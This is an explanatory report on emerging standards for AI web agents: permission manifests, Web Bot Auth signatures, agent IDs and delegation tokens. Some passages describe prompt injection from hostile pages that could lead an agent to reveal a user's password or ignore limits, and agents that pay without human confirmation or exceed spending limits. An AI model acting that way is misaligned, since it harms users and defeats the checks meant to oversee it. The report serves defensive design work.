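At least three proposals share the name ai.txt, and all mainly concern how AI systems use content. The company Spawning introduced the first in 2023 as a way to refuse text and data mining. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic version from 2025 that sets rules for individual parts of a page, covering training, indexing or summarising.

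*AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, is the broadest of these proposals. A site writes lines such as "Training: deny" or "Attribution: required" and can set separate terms for each named crawler. If the file has no Training line, training is denied by default. The draft describes the file as advisory and requires servers to enforce their limits by other means. It doesn't specify what happens when ai.txt and another file disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues found few conflicts between ai.txt and robots.txt, but few ai.txt files exist. Originality.ai counted 397 in May 2026.

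### Rules for buttons and forms

Marro and colleagues propose agent-permissions.json for actions these formats don't cover. Their example is a travel assistant that may check seats but needs a person's approval before it pays. A site has no standard way to publish that rule today, so it either blocks agents altogether or builds a login system for them. The proposal comes from the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group (LAS-WG), whose members include researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Microsoft.

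The file sits at a fixed address, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, and a page can link to a different file with its own rules. Most of the file is rules for page elements. Each rule allows or forbids an action on the elements that match a selector, the pattern web developers already use to pick out parts of a page. The specification, LAS-WG's *agent-permissions.json*, defines fifteen actions, including following a link, filling in a field and uploading a file. A rule can also limit the rate of actions, cap simultaneous actions (a setting called "burst"), restrict the hours or require human confirmation.

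Harbour Books wants agents to search its catalogue at a moderate pace and to buy only when a person has confirmed the payment. Its manifest could look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    {"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "scroll_page", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
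    {"verb": "follow_link", "selector": "a", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"rate_limit":
       {"max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 60}}},
    {"verb": "set_input_value",
     "selector": "#search input, #checkout input", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"burst": 2, "rate_limit":
       {"max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 60}}},
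    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": ".add-to-basket",
     "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}}
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {"directive": "MUST NOT",
     "description": "Buy more than two signed copies per customer."}
  ],
  "api": [
    {"type": "openapi",
     "endpoint": "https://harbour.example/openapi.yaml",
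     "description": "Search the catalogue and check stock"}
  ]
}
```

An agent that follows the manifest checks each step before taking it. It may search for a title up to ten times a minute, with no more than two searches running at once. It may put a book in the basket and fill in the delivery address. Before it clicks the payment button, the software that controls its browser looks up the rule. LAS-WG's *Agent Permissions Python Library* returns two results for such a click: the site allows it, and a human must confirm it. The agent's own software then has to stop and ask the customer.

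The line "strict": true forbids every action that no rule allows. The payment rule depends on this line because a program can often submit a form without clicking its button, and the format treats submitting and clicking as different actions. If the shop set "strict" to false, an agent could obey every rule in the file and still pay without asking anyone. The strict setting also applies to scrolling, so the manifest has a line allowing it.

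The rate limits also have a gap, because they apply to each running copy of an agent. If a thousand customers' agents search at once, the shop may receive 10,000 searches a minute from agents that are all within the rules. Marro and colleagues observe that harm often comes from scale, but only the shop's server can limit the total.

The guideline about signed copies is written in ordinary language because no single button corresponds to it. The agent's software includes the guideline in the model's instructions, but the model may misread or ignore it. Software can block a forbidden click more reliably because it stops the click before it reaches the page.

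The last entry points to an API, which lets programs exchange data with the shop directly. Marro and colleagues consider an API nearly always better than clicking through pages, because it is more reliable for the agent and easier for the site to monitor. However, the manifest has no field for limits on API calls, so the shop would have to set those in the API itself.

### Would finer rules replace blanket blocking?

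Marro and colleagues argue that sites block all agents because they can't tell useful ones from harmful ones, and that many agents would follow rules if sites published them. A site could then block only the agents that break its manifest.

This is plausible for a bookshop, which gains when an agent completes a purchase. It is much less plausible for a site funded by advertising, because even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at the ads, and Marro and colleagues accept that their format suits such sites poorly. TinyFish, which sells web agents, objects in *The successor trap* that new file formats treat the problem as one of communication, while companies whose agents browse like people have strong commercial reasons to seek access.

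Large companies with reputations to protect are the operators most likely to comply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers stayed out of the site that Kim and colleagues closed to them, but Chen and colleagues note that the big companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers a fetch that a user requests. Marro and colleagues put more hope in the software libraries that developers use to build agents. If those libraries checked manifests by default, a developer would have to switch the check off to ignore the rules. Today's AI programs don't seem to look for such files unprompted. In Linehan's logs, no AI bot ever requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist. Missing a guide does little harm, but an agent can't comply with a permission manifest that it never looks for.

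Even if many agents complied, the bookshop would struggle to identify those that didn't.

| Rule | What the shop's server can see |
|---|---|
| Ten searches a minute | The searches, but not always whether one agent made them |
| No forms except search | The submitted form, but not whether a person or an agent sent it |
| A person confirms payment | The order, but not who approved it |
| Two signed copies per customer | The order history, if the customer uses one account |

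If the shop can see when an agent breaks a limit, it can usually enforce that limit on its own server without a manifest. Publishing the limit still helps a compliant agent, which can slow down before the server refuses its requests. But the shop can't tell from a payment request whether the customer approved it or the agent went ahead alone, so it has to trust the agent's operator to follow the confirmation rule. It might learn of a breach only when a customer disputes the charge.

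The shop could set a trap, such as a button that people can't see and the manifest forbids agents to click, so that any click on it comes from a program that is breaking the rules. This would catch careless programs, but it wouldn't show that the others comply, and the manifest gives an agent no way to prove that it does. Marro and colleagues tell developers that compliant agents will be blocked less often, but this incentive is weaker if sites can't recognise which agents comply.

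The ordinary-language guidelines also carry a risk for the agent, because a dishonest shop could write one that says an agent MUST add insurance to every order. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the manifest as untrusted text and to restrict which parts of it can affect important actions. An agent could accept guidelines that forbid something and check with the user before following any that require something.

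### Adoption so far

Marro and colleagues built the Python library and a tool that generates manifests from plain-language rules, but they name no website or agent company that uses the format. LAS-WG describes the specification as a work in progress, and its page lists no releases.

Sites have also been slow to adopt other new formats. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes a scan based on the 200,000 most visited domains, in which 78% of sites had a robots.txt file. Two newer kinds of file, which point agents to a site's tools and APIs, appeared on fewer than 15 sites combined. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites earlier research that found TDMRep, a file for refusing text and data mining under EU law, on only 45 hosts.

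The history of llms.txt suggests that permission manifests could spread faster through website builders. A company such as Wix knows which button takes payment in each of its shop templates, so it could write one manifest for thousands of shops. The builder would then choose the rules, and probably few shop owners would read them.

A builder would first have to pick a format. W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026) announced a proposed group for machine-readable agent policies, which needed five supporters to start. *Machine-Readable Permissions for Web-Interacting Agents*, a post on a forum for agent developers, promotes a file called openterms.json that covers reading, purchases and training. Each additional format makes it more work for agent developers to comply with all of them and makes it easier for them to justify not supporting any.

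*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) tries to add the missing enforcement. Under its agents.txt proposal, each agent states its purpose in its request, and the server automatically applies the matching rule, so a request marked "training" gets the terms for training crawlers. The paper says this makes agents.txt more than an honour system, but that is true only for visitors that describe themselves accurately. The paper's sample file has a rule refusing any "malicious-bot", but a malicious program has no reason to identify itself as one. A server needs evidence of who sent the request before it can rely on such a label.

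## Signed requests: Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that lets a website check who sent an automated request. The operator of a crawler or agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key on the operator's domain. An IETF working group adopted the draft in September 2026, about a year after the first companies began using earlier versions.

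### Why names and addresses fall short

The user-agent string is easy to forge. It also serves two purposes, as Meunier and Major explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the current draft. An agent that drives a Chromium browser may need to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but it also needs its own name so that sites can tell it apart.

It is often unclear whose IP address is whose. When an AI company rents servers, the cloud provider and the AI company both publish the same addresses as their own. The AI company can avoid this confusion by buying a block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may already have a bad reputation because of its last owner.

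Site operators gave examples at an IETF meeting in Madrid in July 2025, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Chris Needham of the BBC said that bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com, even with robots.txt in place, and that few of them published the networks they came from. Casey Gowrie of Vercel, which hosts websites, said the company could verify more than 100 bots but had to maintain a library of different methods to do it. Google, which operates a crawler, also wanted to stop other programs from damaging that crawler's reputation.

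An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. That works for a few partners, but no operator can do this with every site on the web, and changing a password means contacting everyone who holds it.

### How public-key signatures work

A public-key signature identifies the sender as a password would, but without a shared secret. The operator generates two matching keys, which are long numbers, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Software combines the private key with a piece of text to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but nobody can use the public key to make a signature. If one character of the text changes, the check fails.

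Servers between a visitor and a website often add or rewrite headers, which would break a signature over the whole request. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024, lets the sender sign only selected parts of a request and list them. Developers working on web payments announced a first version of the scheme in 2013, in *HTTP Signatures draft published at IETF*. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2020), in *Signing HTTP Messages*, made it a project of the IETF's HTTP group.

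RFC 9421 leaves open which parts to sign and where to find the public key. Web Bot Auth settles both questions for automated visitors.

### One signed request

Suppose the operator of a travel assistant owns the domain assistant.example. Before the assistant visits any site, the operator publishes its public key in a file called a key directory. The file has the same address on every domain, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory, and looks like this, with the long values shortened:

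```
{
  "keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "kid": "NFcWBst6...",
    "x": "JrQLj5P_...",
    "use": "sig",
    "nbf": 1796083200,
    "exp": 1803859200
  }]
}
```

The value of "x" is the public key, and "kid" is a fingerprint computed from it. The last two lines give the dates between which the key is valid, 1 December 2026 and 1 March 2027, in seconds since the start of 1970.

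At 9:00 UTC on 5 December, the assistant asks an airline for its New York fares:

```
GET /fares/new-york HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input starts by listing the signed parts, which are @authority, the name of the requested website, and the Signature-Agent entry. It then gives the times when the signature was created and will expire, here five minutes apart. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The "keyid" value is the fingerprint of the key, and the tag distinguishes Web Bot Auth from other uses of RFC 9421. A request can carry more than one signature,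 so the label "sig1" shows which entries in the three headers belong together.

The assistant's software signs a short text that it assembles from these parts:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
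```

The airline's server, or the CDN in front of it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers. If they are malformed, it can reply with code 400 (Bad Request).
2. It looks for a key with the right fingerprint among those it has stored for assistant.example. If it has none, it fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection. It has to ignore redirects and accept only a reply with code 200.
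3. It assembles the same short text from the request as it arrived, with its own name in the first line.
4. It checks the signature against the text and the key, and compares the expiry time with the clock.

A signed request can be verified, invalid or, if the server can't get the key, unverified. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one clue among others while the system is new. A site can reply to an unsigned request with code 403 and use a header to ask for a signature.

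In the second step, the server has to look up the domain and the key together. Suppose an impostor publishes a key at impostor.example and sends the airline a request that correctly names that domain. The airline stores the key. The impostor then signs another request with the same key but puts assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header. If the airline searches its stored keys by fingerprint alone, it will find a match and attribute the request to the assistant. The assistant's operator can't detect or stop this, because the airline never checks the operator's directory.

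### What an impostor can do with a copy

Encryption hides a request on its way to the airline, so an impostor would probably have to copy it from a server log or a proxy that relays the traffic. The table shows what the impostor could do with an exact copy of the request above.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Send it to hotel.example | Fails, because the hotel's server puts its own name in the first line of the text |
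| Replace the Signature-Agent address | Fails, because the address is part of the signed text |
| Send it to the airline at 9:10 | Fails, because the signature expired at 9:05 |
| Send it at 9:10 with a later expiry time | Fails, because the expiry time is part of the signed text |
| Send it to the airline again at 9:03 | Works |
| Use its headers to request another of the airline's pages at 9:03 | Works |

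The exact repeat at 9:03 works because nothing in the request limits it to a single use. The request for another page works because the assistant signed the name of the website but not the page or the type of request. The draft requires only the website's name to be signed, though it recommends signing more. If the assistant also signs "@method" and "@path", the copy works only for the same type of request to the same page. The assistant can also sign the complete address, including the search terms at the end, but the signature then breaks if a CDN reorders those terms.

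None of these settings protects the body of a request, where a browser puts the contents of a form. An operator can protect it by adding and signing a digest, a short value computed from the body. Meunier and Major don't require one, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and computing a digest would slow down programs that send large amounts of data. That is reasonable for crawlers, but an agent that fills in payment forms should include the digest. Without it, anyone who copies the agent's request could change the form contents and reuse the signature.

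To stop an exact repeat of a request, the assistant can include a nonce, a random value used only once. The airline has to store each nonce until the signature expires and share the list among all its servers. The draft leaves this tracking to each site.

An operator can also undo the protection by computing one signature and reusing it all day. The signature then works like a password. If it covers only the website's name, anyone who steals a copy could use it to access any page on that site until midnight. The draft's test examples stay valid for about a century, and Meunier and Major warn developers not to copy them.

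### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the listed parts of the request holds a private key whose matching public key appears in the directory at the named address. The main benefit for the airline is that it can recognize a returning visitor even if the visitor has moved to new servers or changed its keys, because the directory's address stays the same. The airline can then limit, admit or block that address as it does IP addresses now.

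A signature is not evidence that an agent behaves well. Anyone can register a domain, even one that resembles a famous company's, and publish a key. An operator whose agent has been blocked can return under a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

Web Bot Auth also doesn't identify the user. The draft excludes human users and leaves it to other standards to show that a user has authorised an agent. It has no field for the AI model in use, so an operator can switch models and keep signing with the same key.

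Even the operator may be unclear when an agent uses a rented browser. Companies such as Browserbase run browsers in the cloud for other firms' agents and sign the requests, so a website learns which company owns the browser but not who is directing it. Cloudflare has the same problem with its own Browser Rendering service, which rents out browsers and also runs Cloudflare's URL Scanner. Lee explains that the scanner signs with its own key so that websites can tell it from Browser Rendering's other customers.

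The draft allows the agent and the rented browser to both sign the same request. The browser's signature then covers the agent's, which proves that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent allowed the browser to act for it.

A missing signature doesn't prove anything about the visitor either, because the visitor may be a person, a local agent, or a crawler whose operator doesn't know about Web Bot Auth.

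### Stolen keys, outages and privacy

Anyone who steals the assistant's private key can sign requests as the assistant. The operator's only remedy is to delete the public key from its directory, and each website keeps accepting the stolen key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. Meunier and Major provide no way to warn sites sooner. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster measure, but those only limit the reuse of old signatures, and a thief with the key can make new ones.

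If an operator's key directory is offline, websites have to keep the keys they already hold. Otherwise, a fault on the operator's server would lock its agent out of every site at once. However, the operator then can't withdraw a stolen key until the directory is back online.

Checking signatures creates a risk for the website too, because its server fetches whatever address a stranger puts in the Signature-Agent header. An attacker could give the address of a machine on the company's private network or of an enormous file. The draft therefore advises sites to refuse private addresses, limit file size and set a timeout.

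Meunier and Major advise operators who don't want to be identified to avoid the protocol. They also discourage keys that belong to one person, because sites could use such a key to track or profile its owner. A key for a large company's cloud browser reveals little about any one user, but an agent run from a personal domain can be linked to the person who runs it. In the draft's own example of two signatures on one request, the agent is at agent.alice.example, so every site it visits could recognise it as Alice's.

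### A card that describes the agent

The airline now has a verified address for its visitor but still doesn't know what the visitor is for. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish a description in a standard format, the Signature Agent Card. The travel assistant's card could look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/card",
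  "client_name": "Example Travel Assistant",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@assistant.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://assistant.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "comparing and booking flights",
    "rfc9309-product-token": "ExampleTravel",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
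  }
}
```

The "client_id" line gives the card's own address, and "jwks_uri" gives the address of the key directory. The card also gives the airline a contact, the number of requests per second to expect, and the name the assistant looks for in robots.txt. Another line states that the assistant follows robots.txt. If the operator omits that line, sites should assume that the assistant may ignore the file. The "trigger" line has only two values, "fetcher" for visits that a user starts and "crawler" for visits that no user starts. An agent that logs in and pays would presumably count as a fetcher, just like a program that reads a single page.

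Everything under "web_bot_auth" is the operator's own claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating it as verified behaviour. But the signature makes some of these claims easier to test. If the airline's robots.txt closes /account/ and a request for that page arrives with the assistant's signature, the airline knows which operator broke its promise to obey robots.txt.

The same proposal defines a registry as a text file with one address per line, each leading to a card or a key directory. Anyone can publish one, either publicly or behind a login. A small site could use a registry it trusts instead of looking up every operator itself. The proposal doesn't specify whom a registry should list, so a registry's usefulness depends on who maintains it.

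The card is less settled than the signatures. Its latest version, from 27 October 2026, is still the work of three individuals at Cloudflare and Amazon, and several fields have a "TODO" where the format should be. Guerreiro and colleagues also write that the protocol the card builds on prohibits the kind of Signature-Agent entry that would point to a card, but the protocol's September draft permits it.

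### From Cloudflare's proposal to a working-group draft

Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, sent two drafts to an IETF mailing list in April 2025, one on signing requests and one on the key directory. Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth to its customers in May. The drafts were about web crawlers. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the request for a first meeting, left out most uses by agents as too uncertain and complex.

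At that meeting in Madrid, 120 people agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work, one disagreed and six had no opinion. They were less satisfied with the proposed charter, and one of the chairs said it clearly needed work. A two-hour side meeting afterwards led to several changes, according to IETF's *Web Bot Authentication*.

The IETF approved the charter on 23 October 2025. The final version, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers AI agents that act for users, as well as crawlers, web archivers and link checkers. It excludes the identity of the user, the reputation of particular bots, a vocabulary for bots' intentions and methods for detecting bots that don't take part. An earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of programs, while the final version says the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

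The charter also set three deadlines. The group was to submit two standards by the end of April 2026, one for signing requests and one for conveying more information about bots. A guide to running the system was due by the end of August. The group missed all three deadlines. In March 2026, the signing draft still had no formal standing at the IETF, although Sandor Major of Google had joined Meunier as co-author. The two later merged the signing and directory drafts into one document.

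The working group adopted the merged draft on 1 September 2026 (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text but does not mean it has approved the text as a standard. The adopted version was still current at the end of October, when Guerreiro and colleagues cited it.

### Objections in the working group

Much of the delay began at the group's first meeting after the charter, in Montréal in November 2025. The IETF's minutes (2025) record that Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and asked what problem they were meant to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question. Meunier conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution, and David Schinazi, a chair, said the chairs had perhaps "jumped the gun" too. Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare later wrote a document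 on use cases, *webbotauth usecases* (2026), and the group held an interim meeting on the subject in April.

Some objections were technical. Campbell thought mutual TLS, in which a visitor presents a certificate while opening the encrypted connection, would use fewer resources. But if a site uses a CDN, the visitor's connection ends at the CDN's server, and the certificate never reaches the site. Meunier and Major put the signature in the request so that it can pass through such intermediaries.

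Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can publish somebody else's public key on their own domain and so appear to be the source of the key owner's requests. Since August 2026, the draft has limited this by requiring every signed request to include a Signature-Agent address in the signed text, so an impostor can't attach a different domain to it. The draft also recommends that operators sign the directory with each key it contains, which someone who has only copied the public keys can't do.

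Others worried about what sites would do with the signatures. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, which wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can block it or show it different prices. The draft states that signing is voluntary and that a missing signature gives a site no grounds for treating a visitor differently. But a shop is free to ignore this and could refuse every unsigned program it detects, in which case the magazine would have to choose between being blocked and being recognised.

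Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care who a bot is or only how it behaves, since identity is a poor guide to behaviour. Nottingham replied that identity has useful properties, but acknowledged that bots would build reputations over time, which could favour a few established ones. John Levine compared the problem to email spam, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades.

Gillmor feared that sites and unidentified bots would keep trying to outwit each other regardless, and that Web Bot Auth would mainly create a fast lane for operators with money. Cooper said commercial operators would be fine and that the group should think about independent ones with few resources. Meunier said he also wanted bots to have fair access. To sign requests, an operator needs only a domain, a key and software, and developers have already written libraries for several programming languages.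 The harder problem for a newcomer is that a website can verify its signature and still have no reason to trust it. The charter requires the group to address the effects on the openness of the web in its guide to running the system, which is due in August.

Rescorla's objection was the broadest. He argued in Montréal that the internet is for users and that anonymous browsing is worth protecting, so the group should help sites withstand heavy traffic without singling out particular bots. He then wrote an alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system in which a site can tell wanted traffic from unwanted and limit its rate, but can't connect a request to a specific sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave each proposal 40 minutes (IETF, 2026). The group adopted the signing draft in September without ruling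 out the anonymous alternative.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare is the best-documented user of the system. It has checked signatures for its customers' sites since 2025, and in August 2025 Lee named the first agents in a new category, "signed agents". The table lists what other companies have said about themselves.

| Company | What it signs | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Browser Rendering, URL Scanner | Requests to sites on its network |
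| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent (2025) and its present cloud browser | No information |
| Browserbase | Browsers it rents to AI applications | No information |
| Anchor Browser | Browsers it rents to developers | No information |
| Block | Goose, an open-source agent | No information |
| Vercel | Its internal bots | More than 100 bots, some by their signatures |

The entries for Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Block come from Cloudflare's announcement, which includes statements from all three. Vercel's come from Gowrie's talk in Madrid. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that Google is experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent and that Amazon's web firewall checks signatures. Both claims are second-hand, though plausible because the two companies employ people who helped write the drafts. Card networks have also based schemes for agents' purchases on the same signatures.

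A site can still treat a signed request as bot traffic and block it. Lee notes that Cloudflare always gives requests from its own Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, the score for traffic that is almost certainly automated. A site that blocks all traffic with a low score will block these requests unless its owner makes an exception.

Nearly all of these signers run their browsers in data centres, where the operator can keep its private key on its own servers. Agents that run on people's laptops are harder to include, because anyone could extract the operator's key from the installed program and sign as the operator. Giving each copy its own key would avoid that, but each key would then identify one person, which is the tracking problem that Meunier and Major warn about. In Madrid, Schinazi said the first charter deliberately left out agents on a user's laptop. Gowrie, asked there about AI-driven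 browsers, wasn't sure how Vercel would handle them. He thought those in data centres should probably be verified, and those on people's own machines would be treated much as they are today.

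## Identifying the user behind an agent

Suppose 10,000 people use the same cloud-hosted shopping agent, and one of them places orders with stolen cards. The agent's operator signs every request, so the shop knows which company the orders came from but not which user placed them. The shop can block the operator, but that also turns away 9,999 honest customers. If each of them brings in $2 of profit a month, the block costs the shop almost $20,000 a month.

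Requiring a login helps a shop because it can then close a thief's account. But the thief can have the agent open another account, and that sign-up comes from the same data centre as every honest sign-up. The shop also can't tell an agent using a stolen password from one sent by the account's owner.

### Passwords and OAuth

The simplest way to let an agent into an account is to give it the password. The agent can then do anything the owner can, including changing the password and locking the owner out. The password also becomes part of what the model reads, so text on a hostile page might trick the model into revealing it.

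OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets one service use part of a person's account at another without learning the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a traveller who wants an online calendar to show flights booked with an airline. A typical login goes like this:

1. The traveller clicks a button in the calendar to connect the airline. The calendar sends the traveller's browser to the airline's login page, with a note of the access it wants, such as reading bookings.
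2. The traveller types the password on the airline's own page, so the calendar never receives it. The airline asks whether the calendar may read bookings, and the traveller agrees.
3. The airline sends the browser back to the calendar with a code that works once.
4. The calendar's server exchanges the code for an access token, a string that stands for the permission the traveller gave.
5. The calendar sends the token each time it asks for bookings, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

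An agent can take the calendar's place in this process.

| | Password | OAuth token |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Anything the traveller can | Only what the traveller approved |
| How long access lasts | Until the traveller changes the password | Until the token expires |
| How to withdraw it | Change the password | Cancel one token |
| What the airline sees | The traveller logging in | A program with the traveller's permission |

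OAuth only helps if the airline offers it for the task. An agent that clicks through the airline's ordinary pages in a logged-in browser has no token of its own and can do anything the traveller can do on the site.

OpenID Connect extends OAuth, which handles permission, so that sites can also identify users. Most people know it from buttons such as "Sign in with Google". Google, as the identity provider, checks the password and gives the site an ID token, a signed statement of who the user is.

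### An ID for each conversation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for agents, similar to the ID token that identifies a person. The ID attaches to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session, rather than to the model, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. Opening a new chat creates a new instance, and so does regenerating an answer, because the conversation can then branch.

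The ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier could be as simple as a code for the AI system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any information that could help someone decide how to treat the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that this one created.

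In one example, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several websites. Each site can only block the agent from its own pages. If the agent shows every site the same ID, the operator receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. In another example, a person tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts helper agents at several AI companies. The police could follow the links from a helper's ID back to the original agent. They may also be able to do this by tracing IP addresses, so the IDs might only save them time.

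This works only if sites can trust the ID. Encryption stops an attacker from altering an ID on its way to the site, and a digital signature stops anyone from inventing one in an AI company's name. The company also has to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent instance it identifies sends, so that an attacker can't attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

The card thief could soon get around these IDs by starting a new chat, which comes with a new ID. The shop needs to know that both chats belong to the same person, but Chan and colleagues would add a user identifier only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's AI system works with critical infrastructure. They are also cautious about requiring IDs in general. They recommend limited trials, mainly for agents that make financial transactions or contact people, and they want services to stay open to agents without IDs, perhaps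 with lower rate limits.

People who run their own agents have no AI company to issue an ID, so strictly requiring one would shut them out. Chan and colleagues suggest issuing IDs to them through an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

### Proof that a user sent the agent

South and colleagues build on this idea and add the user's permission. An agent in their system carries three tokens:

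| Token | What the airline learns from it |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is, as in an ordinary OpenID Connect login |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is and, if the operator includes them, its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | That this user has authorised this agent to do certain things |

The traveller logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there, a step that the AI company could carry out automatically. The traveller then signs the delegation token. For a trip to New York, it could contain this:

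```
{
  "user_token": "hash of the user's ID token",
  "agent_token": "hash of the Agent-ID token",
  "goal": "book one flight to New York",
  "site": "airline.example",
  "spending_limit": "400 USD",
  "expires": "2026-12-06T09:00:00Z",
  "revocation": "https://id.example/revoked",
  "log": "https://assistant.example/log"
}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer text. The two hashes at the top tie the permission to one user and one agent, so nobody can transfer it to another. The airline checks the traveller's signature, confirms with the identity provider that the other two tokens are genuine, and then checks whether the traveller has cancelled the permission. If these checks pass, it sells the agent a ticket for up to $400.

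A user's signature is weaker evidence of consent when the agent runs in the cloud. A person needs software to sign with a cryptographic key, and if that software runs on the agent operator's servers, the operator could sign without asking the user. An airline that receives a signed booking request would then have only the operator's word that the traveller agreed. A signature made with a key on the traveller's own phone would be better evidence.

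It is also hard to write good limits for an agent. Most people would rather type "don't touch my work files" than fill in a permissions form, but a model may misread that sentence or ignore it because of instructions on a hostile page. South and colleagues propose that a language model turn the sentence into a precise list of files and services, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. Lists suit resources such as folders and accounts. They suit open-ended tasks such as booking a flight much less well, because no list can define which flights are sensible. An agent could ask the user about every doubtful case, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

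A spending limit can also fail if the token is valid at more than one shop. Two shops that check the same $400 token at the same moment may both find the full amount available, so the agent can spend $800. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that sets the money aside before approving a purchase, much as a hotel places a hold on a card, and then issues a credential that works only once.

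The scheme depends on each website accepting the tokens and enforcing their limits. A user may also have to approve the agent separately at each site, as people do when they connect a new email program to several accounts. South and colleagues suggest that sites use robots.txt to direct agents to a page where they can present their credentials.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

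If an agent buys a $900 ticket for a traveller who set a limit of $400, the loss falls on the traveller, the airline or the agent's operator, because nobody can collect money from a program. South and colleagues turn to agency law, which determines when one person is bound by what another does on their behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be bound by an act they never approved if the other side reasonably believed they had approved it. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to software.

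If they do apply it, much will probably depend on how the agent got into the account. An agent with the traveller's password looks to the airline like a customer buying a ticket. The traveller would probably have to pay and then try to recover the money from the operator, whose terms of service may limit what it owes. If the agent presented a token with a $400 limit and the airline charged $900, the airline could hardly claim it reasonably believed the traveller had agreed. But the traveller would probably be bound by the purchase of a $390 ticket for the wrong day, because it is within the token's limits.

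The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, supports a similar result. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. Checking a delegation token could be such a procedure if the airline and the traveller had agreed to use it.

South and colleagues also discuss a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. They take the ruling as a sign that companies may be liable for their AI agents. But it doesn't settle who would be liable for the $900 ticket, because Air Canada's chatbot acted for Air Canada, while a shopping agent belongs to one party and takes its instructions from another.

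### Cloudflare's identifiers

Delegation tokens would be of little use until AI companies, identity providers and websites all changed their systems. Cloudflare has started with Hashed User IDs, a tool that a site can use without the AI companies or identity providers. Cloudflare says it generates these IDs by cryptographic hashing, separately for each domain. The same account at a shop always produces the same ID, and the shop can refuse requests that carry it.

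Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use these IDs to act against one account behind a shared agent. The shop can block the card thief's account and keep serving the other 9,999 customers. But the ID is tied to an account, so it doesn't help with guests who check out without logging in or stop the thief from opening a second account. Cloudflare's check for throwaway email addresses makes opening another account somewhat harder.

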